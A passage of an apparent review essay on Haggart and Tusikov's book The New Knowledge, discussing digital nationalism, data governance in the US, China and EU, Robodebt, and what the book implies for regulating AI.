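The November rule applies to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from embargoed countries, according to CNN reporting cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the rule would also require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to prevent Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely.

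A Chinese company that rents computing time in Malaysia imports no chips, so the purpose of the rule isn't clear from China's imports alone. Indonesia's position is also close to what Haggart and Tusikov would predict. It has promised to let personal data flow to the United States, and American companies would need their government's permission to send chips to Indonesia.

Calling the United States feudalist doesn't help anyone predict whether it will sell chips to China, because both selling and refusing count as exercising control. Selling can keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and refusing can slow them down. The administration itself was divided over how to regulate overseas sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The realist explanation, that security comes first, is also simpler.

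### China

China is the main challenger. It blocks many American platforms, supports its own companies and extends their reach through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment in foreign infrastructure. Haggart and Tusikov see it as a digital economic nationalist that wants to become a knowledge feudalist. They also argue that Chinese companies are more than tools of the government, contrary to the common view. The state needs them for growth as well as surveillance, and has let them use grey areas in its own rules to raise money abroad.

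As evidence of China's rise, Haggart and Tusikov cite Peter Buckley and colleagues, who found that China's share of the world's rents from intangible assets (payments above what a competitive market would yield) grew from 6 percent in 2000 to more than 19 percent in 2019. That share roughly tripled, but China's share of world output grew even faster over the same period, from under 4 percent to about 16 percent. The figures show that China became a large owner of valuable knowledge, but not that it was more successful in this area than in its economy as a whole.

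China's data rules fit the nationalist category fairly well. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 made companies follow an official procedure before sending personal data abroad. In March 2024 regulators relaxed the requirements, exempting most companies that send ordinary personal data about fewer than 100,000 people in a year. They kept security reviews for very large transfers and for "important data", which the government defines. The exemption suggests that the government wants to control which data leaves China rather than keep all of it in the country.

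Haggart and Tusikov are right that democracies also support their own technology companies and watch their citizens. But they put China and Europe in one economic category, which was not meant to measure political freedom and hides a difference that matters a great deal to the people who live there. They acknowledge in their notes that the Chinese law does not treat privacy as a fundamental right or restrain government bodies from collecting data.

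### The European Union

The EU uses both strategies. It coordinates efforts to build a European AI industry, which is digital economic nationalism, and it insists that only sparkling wine from one part of France may be called champagne, which is closer to knowledge feudalism. In 2021 Germany also rejected calls to waive patents on Covid-19 vaccines, although the United States, the leading knowledge feudalist, backed relaxing them that year.

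The European Union's best-known policy is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018. It gives residents rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it and often to have it erased. It also lets data move freely between member states under common rules. Drawing on the legal scholar Angela Daly, Haggart and Tusikov therefore see the GDPR as building a market in personal data as well as protecting people. A company that follows the rules can still collect and trade the data.

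The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and many governments have copied it to keep access to the European market. By 2021, according to the UN's trade and development body, 67 of 120 countries outside the EU had a similar law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the *Brussels effect*. At a conference in Germany, Haggart and Tusikov called it neocolonial, because other countries live under rules they had no say in making. Their hosts were dismayed and replied that Europe had good intentions. When they asked what a smaller country could do instead, they were told it could choose between the American, Chinese and European models.

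The complaint about democracy is fair, although a country that copies the GDPR can also change it, and its citizens may welcome the protection. The label "knowledge feudalist" is less convincing. Haggart and Tusikov describe the GDPR as both a nationalist policy and an attempt by the EU to become a knowledge feudalist. By their definition, a feudalist's companies already own the valuable knowledge, but American companies often hold the data that the GDPR regulates. Strange's idea of structural power describes the EU well without the extra category.

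Events since the book's publication fit digital economic nationalism much better. In 2026 the European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, AI and cloud computing, as Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) reports. One part, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, deals with Europe's shortage of computing capacity and reliance on outside providers. Several European organisations support the act, while others, mostly non-European, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

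The EU's proposed cloud and AI act would use government purchasing to reduce reliance on a few foreign providers. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as a problem of information security. Although EU policy is nationalist about who runs the servers, it still lets data move fairly freely across borders. In 2023 the EU approved a new arrangement for sending personal data to American companies that promise to protect it.

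### The case against digital nationalism

Supporters of free trade say policies like these make everyone poorer. Data localisation raises the cost of doing business, because a company may need separate servers in each country, and it can keep data from researchers who would use it well. It doesn't necessarily make data safer. A protected company has less reason to improve, and may become a monopoly at home instead of competing abroad. Small countries probably suffer most, because they have few customers to spread the cost over.

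Haggart and Tusikov reply that free data flows mostly benefit countries that are already ahead, and that restrictions can leave room for new competitors. Their best evidence is China, where large internet companies did develop behind such barriers. But China has more than a billion potential customers, so its experience may not apply to a country like Canada, which has about 40 million. China's relaxation of its data rules in 2024 also suggests that the barriers are expensive even for a very large country. The political scientist Dan Breznitz, on whom Haggart and Tusikov rely for much of their economics, advises communities to innovate in ways that suit their strengths rather than aim only for the top of the global hierarchy.

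The New Knowledge also criticises digital economic nationalism. A country that adopts it wants to replace the leader but accepts the system that made the leader powerful. If it succeeds, other countries will have to pay a different owner for knowledge. The challenger has the same reasons as the leader to collect as much data as possible, and to watch people to get it. Data localisation can even help a government spy on its own citizens by keeping their data within easy reach.

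There are already signs of this. In December 2023 China banned the export of technology for processing rare earths, an industry it dominates, much as the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. Even Sidewalk Labs' patent concession at Quayside applied only to Canadians, so a Brazilian company that wanted to build on the patents would have gained nothing.

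## What the book implies for governing AI, and how it was received

A government that keeps its citizens' data at home still has to decide how to use it. Governments and companies increasingly rely on software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Haggart and Tusikov drafted much of the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their cases involve older systems that sort people or predict what they will do. In a note, they claim their argument also applies "quite straightforwardly" to generative AI.

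### Predictions and standards

Haggart and Tusikov think companies gain power from data partly by selling predictions. A car insurer may offer a discount to drivers who install a device that records their speed, braking and routes. It can then use the records to decide which groups should pay more, including people who drive at night, even if they have to. The book quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who calls much commercial AI "snake oil" and doubts that software can predict who will commit a crime. But even an inaccurate prediction can give its seller power, because an employer who trusts a wrong score may reject an applicant over it.

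The book is less convincing when it suggests that software trained on biased records can only repeat the bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It treated the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Haggart and Tusikov rightly cite this as evidence of discrimination, but the researchers also cut the measured bias by 84 percent by changing the algorithm's target to include health as well as cost.

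Companies can also set standards by building tools that others come to depend on. DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust for an app that warns doctors of kidney injuries. The patients had not agreed to this, and in 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. DeepMind's agreement with the trust also covered prediction tools for many other conditions. If a tool like this becomes the usual way to diagnose a disease, its owner influences what doctors look for. The owner can also keep the algorithm secret, even though public hospitals supplied the records.

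### Robodebt

The book's most detailed government case is Robodebt, an Australian programme that began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Previously, officials had checked records by hand and contacted people individually. The new system took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income they had reported every two weeks.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have been earning it while claiming to earn nothing. The system would treat this as a sign of overpayment and demand money back. Anyone with irregular shifts or seasonal work ran the same risk. The system looked only for overpayments, not underpayments, and people could not see the government's records about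 them, which might have helped them appeal. Some families said that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. It agreed to refund A$721 million to about 400,000 people, as part of a settlement worth A$1.2 billion that also included cancelled debts and compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

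Haggart and Tusikov explain Robodebt partly by dataism, the belief that data is a higher form of knowledge. Yet the programme relied on simple income averaging, which any payroll clerk could have seen was flawed. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the programme began, that this averaging might not comply with the law. Officials who go ahead after such a warning are probably motivated more by the savings than by trust in the data. Haggart and Tusikov partly accept this, since they also say that an unstated purpose of the programme was to make welfare harder to get.

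Commodification wasn't the problem either, because the government already had the data and wasn't selling it. The case better supports the book's claim that governments need their own experts. The welfare agency had few policy specialists left, so the people designing the system knew little about the lives of those it would affect.

In the book's shorter Dutch case, Haggart and Tusikov mistakenly write that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, wrongly accused thousands of people. They seem to have confused it with a separate scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A court did stop SyRI in 2020, because it was opaque and intruded too far on privacy.

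### Collective rights over data

When Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in 2021, the European Commission made it promise to keep Fitbit data apart from its advertising data unless users agreed otherwise. Privacy experts replied that Google didn't need a particular person's data if it had data from somebody statistically similar. Most privacy law depends on individual consent, which is little help when a person can refuse to share anything and still pay more for insurance because of what similar people shared.

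Haggart and Tusikov therefore want to add collective rights to individual ones. They discuss four main approaches:

- **Group privacy** is a right to limit the harm that data processing does to a group. DNA is the clearest case, because one person's sample reveals something about relatives who never gave one.
- **Data justice** treats data as a question of fairness and power. In the legal scholar Linnet Taylor's version, people should be visible enough to get services but not singled out for surveillance, should be able to challenge discrimination, and should be free to stay out of data markets.
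- **Data trusts** put an independent steward in charge of data on behalf of a group.
- **Indigenous data sovereignty** gives Indigenous peoples control over data about their communities, lands and cultures. Research may need the community's consent as well as the individual's.

Haggart and Tusikov are wary of data trusts. Sidewalk Labs proposed one for Quayside but left its structure vague, and the reassuring name can make ordinary data collection look like a public service. Putting data in a trust also leaves open whether anyone should have collected it.

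Indigenous data sovereignty challenges the belief, common among critics of big technology companies, that knowledge should be as open as possible. Some ceremonial objects are so sensitive that an outsider violates them just by looking. Making knowledge of such objects freely available would stop a company from owning it, but would still take control of it away from the Indigenous community.

Group privacy is the hardest of the four to put into law. An algorithm may put people in a group that has no name, changes every week and is unknown to its members. Somebody would have to decide who can complain on the group's behalf. Haggart and Tusikov acknowledge this difficulty and say the idea needs more work.

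Group privacy is also in tension with the right to leave data markets. If a company can learn about people from data on others like them, leaving protects them much less than it seems to. Leaving may also make a group less visible to the services it needs, which is one of the harms Taylor warns about. A ban on certain uses, such as setting health premiums by genetic risk, would protect people whether or not they had opted out.

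### What decommodification would mean for AI

Haggart and Tusikov call their alternative *decommodification*, which means governing knowledge for social benefit and human rights, with limits on buying, selling and hoarding it. It would still allow patents and data collection. They think only the state can impose the limits, because companies have little reason to. Civil society can influence governments but cannot govern, and self-regulation works best where unhappy customers can go elsewhere. They therefore recommend that governments build up their own expertise and take data and intellectual property as seriously as monetary policy.

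In one of their most concrete proposals, Haggart and Tusikov call for making compulsory licences easier to obtain for medical and climate technologies. These licences let a government authorise someone to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. The TRIPS agreement already allows them, but they can be hard to use. In 2003 governments agreed on a special procedure for exporting medicines made under these licences to countries that cannot make their own. Over the next two decades, only Rwanda imported drugs under the procedure, from Canada.

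The left column below lists proposals that Haggart and Tusikov make or support. The right column contains inferences about AI, not proposals from the book.

| Proposal in the book | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|
| Restrict which personal data companies may collect and sell | Keep medical records out of training data unless patients or a public body approved that use |
| Let people stay out of data markets | Let people exclude their data before training begins |
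| Respect Indigenous control over knowledge | Require a community's permission even for material already on the web |
| Make compulsory licences easier for medicine and climate technology | Let a government order paid access to a diagnostic model that public hospitals need |
| Build expertise inside government | Employ people who can test a model without relying on its developer |

The timing in the second row matters because a trained model doesn't store each person's data in a separate file that someone can delete. Reliably removing the influence of one person's data may mean retraining the model.

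The book gives no clear answer on copyright. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* (2026) objects to AI systems trained on creators' works "without consent or compensation". Haggart and Tusikov's criticism of companies that take knowledge from others supports this complaint. But they also criticise copyright for making musical sampling expensive, and paying for training data would make knowledge more of a commodity. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies, but the settlement gave them no say in how anyone uses the models.

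Someone who accepts the book's argument could therefore support free use of published works, provided the resulting models are also open, or could support a writer's right to refuse. Both would limit the companies' control, but only the second would let a novelist keep a book out of training.

### Later writing and Canadian policy

Haggart applied the book's ideas to ChatGPT in a January 2023 article for The Conversation, *Unlike with academics and reporters, you can't check when ChatGPT's telling the truth*. He was concerned with who decides what counts as knowledge. Readers can examine a scholar's methods or a reporter's sources, but they could not see where ChatGPT's answers came from. Chatbots now often link to web pages, which partly answers his objection, but a link doesn't show why the model chose a source or whether it interpreted the source correctly.

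Haggart and Tusikov's more recent articles focus on Canada's dependence on American companies. In May 2025, Tusikov urged Canada in Policy Options to secure its digital sovereignty in the face of American threats. In July 2026, she and Haggart published *Canada can't regulate Big Tech by trusting Big Tech* there, whose title matches the book's distrust of self-regulation.

Canada has adopted the nationalist half of this agenda more readily than the regulatory half. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in Parliament in January 2025. Canada has since pursued domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues instead of comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Former justice minister David Lametti explains the approach there. In the book's terms, this is mostly digital economic nationalism. A data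 centre in Quebec, for example, may make Canada less dependent on the United States without giving anyone more control over how a model uses their data.

The legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) recommends in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that companies disclose which works they trained on and publish their safety policies. He also expects the government's privacy bill to do little for transparency in automated decisions before 2030. Authors and communities can hardly refuse a use they don't know about, so disclosure would help them, though it would not decommodify anything.

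### Does control over data decide who leads?

The book quotes the economist Dan Ciuriak's claim that firms cannot "work around lack of access to data". If this is right, companies with the largest private stores of data should have a lasting advantage over newcomers in AI.

That isn't what happened with general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the strongest, yet neither began with a search engine or a social network. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon is one of the book's main examples of a data monopolist, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, was founded only in 2023.

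Ciuriak could fairly reply that these newcomers had plenty of data, because they used enormous amounts of text from the public web, often without asking permission. In that case, data was necessary but not scarce, and a resource that many competitors can get gives none of them much power over the others. Developers have also found partial ways around a shortage of data, such as training one model on another's answers or having a model practise on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check.

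Chips and money have been harder to replace. Washington's main restrictions on Chinese AI cover chips rather than text. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In Strange's terms, this suggests that power over AI depends on production and finance as well as knowledge. Making advanced chips requires patents and know-how, so the knowledge structure still matters, but not mainly through personal data, the book's main concern.

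The claim holds up better for specialised uses. The public web doesn't contain data on how a hospital's patients respond to treatment, so DeepMind needed the hospital's records. The same is true of a farm's soil history or a factory's breakdowns. Ciuriak's claim is therefore too broad, but it identifies where rules on access to data would make the most difference.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

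The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law to compare with these proposals. It regulates AI largely as a potentially dangerous product, with stricter rules for riskier uses.

The bans in the EU's AI Act come closest to decommodification. Since February 2025, the act has prohibited several uses of AI, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Companies cannot avoid these bans by obtaining consent, so the bans also protect people who agree to terms without reading them.

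Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' decisions to opt out. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Haggart and Tusikov recommend this sort of state capacity.

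The act does much less about ownership and collective control. It doesn't limit how much data a company may accumulate or give communities a general right to refuse the use of their knowledge. The copyright opt-out belongs to the rights holder, so it treats the work as property.

The EU's AI Act classes software that decides who qualifies for welfare as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the main duties for such systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Even then, the act would probably not cover a system like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A law about harmful automated decisions would have covered Robodebt even though its calculations were simple.

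### Feasibility and incentives

Haggart and Tusikov want the state to restrain data collection, although they also show that states want the data themselves. The Australian government ran Robodebt, and American intelligence agencies relied on data from technology companies. They propose a democratically accountable state under pressure from an active civil society. Australia had both, yet its courts, journalists and campaigners took several years to end Robodebt. Haggart and Tusikov admit that it is an open question whether governments have the skills or the desire to do what they propose.

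Developers can also go elsewhere if a small country's rules are too strict. If Canada alone required permission for every training text, companies could train their models abroad and sell them to Canadians, or not offer them in Canada at all. The EU can demand more because its market is much larger. Rules about how organizations use AI within a country are easier to enforce, because a bank or a welfare office cannot move the people it serves abroad.

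The objection about incentives is that fewer people will pay to develop a model or a drug if a government can later make them share it. Compulsory licences reduce this risk by requiring payment to the owner, and a government can limit them to urgent needs or to publicly funded work. Chinese developers already let anyone download powerful models, so exclusive control is evidently not the only reason to build one. But those developers may expect to earn money from related services, and a company can plan for giving away a model in a way that an investor can't plan for a price a future government might set. Licences with conditions known in advance would therefore discourage less investment than a general power to seize useful models.

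### Reception

A search for reviews of *The New Knowledge* turns up mostly library catalogues, booksellers' pages and university publicity, none of which evaluates its argument. On York University's news site, YFile, for example, Tusikov explains why Sidewalk Labs is the book's "leitmotif".

The publisher's endorsements include ones from Susan Sell, a leading scholar of the politics of intellectual property, and José van Dijck. Both are well qualified to judge the book, but neither is detached, because Haggart and Tusikov thank Sell in it and adopt van Dijck's concept of dataism as one of their central ideas. Endorsers also write to recommend a book, so they rarely mention flaws such as an error in an investment figure or a confused account of a Dutch scandal.

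Haggart's 2025 article with Randall Germain is the clearest scholarly development of the theory. Its steps for tracing power make the theory easier for others to test, but this revision is not independent support because Haggart co-wrote the book.

The book is also part of a wider return to Strange's work that began before it was published. Germain edited the collection *Susan Strange and the Future of Global Political Economy* in 2016. A scholar can find Strange's account of structural power useful without accepting the book's claims that knowledge is now the dominant structure, or that the world divides into knowledge feudalists and digital economic nationalists.

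Claims that the book influenced policy also call for caution. Canadian arguments about digital sovereignty and the unpaid use of training data resemble the book's, but disputes over American technology and copyright are much older, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would come from a study that used the book's categories to explain a case Haggart and Tusikov had not chosen, and compared that explanation with a simpler one, such as monopoly or national security.
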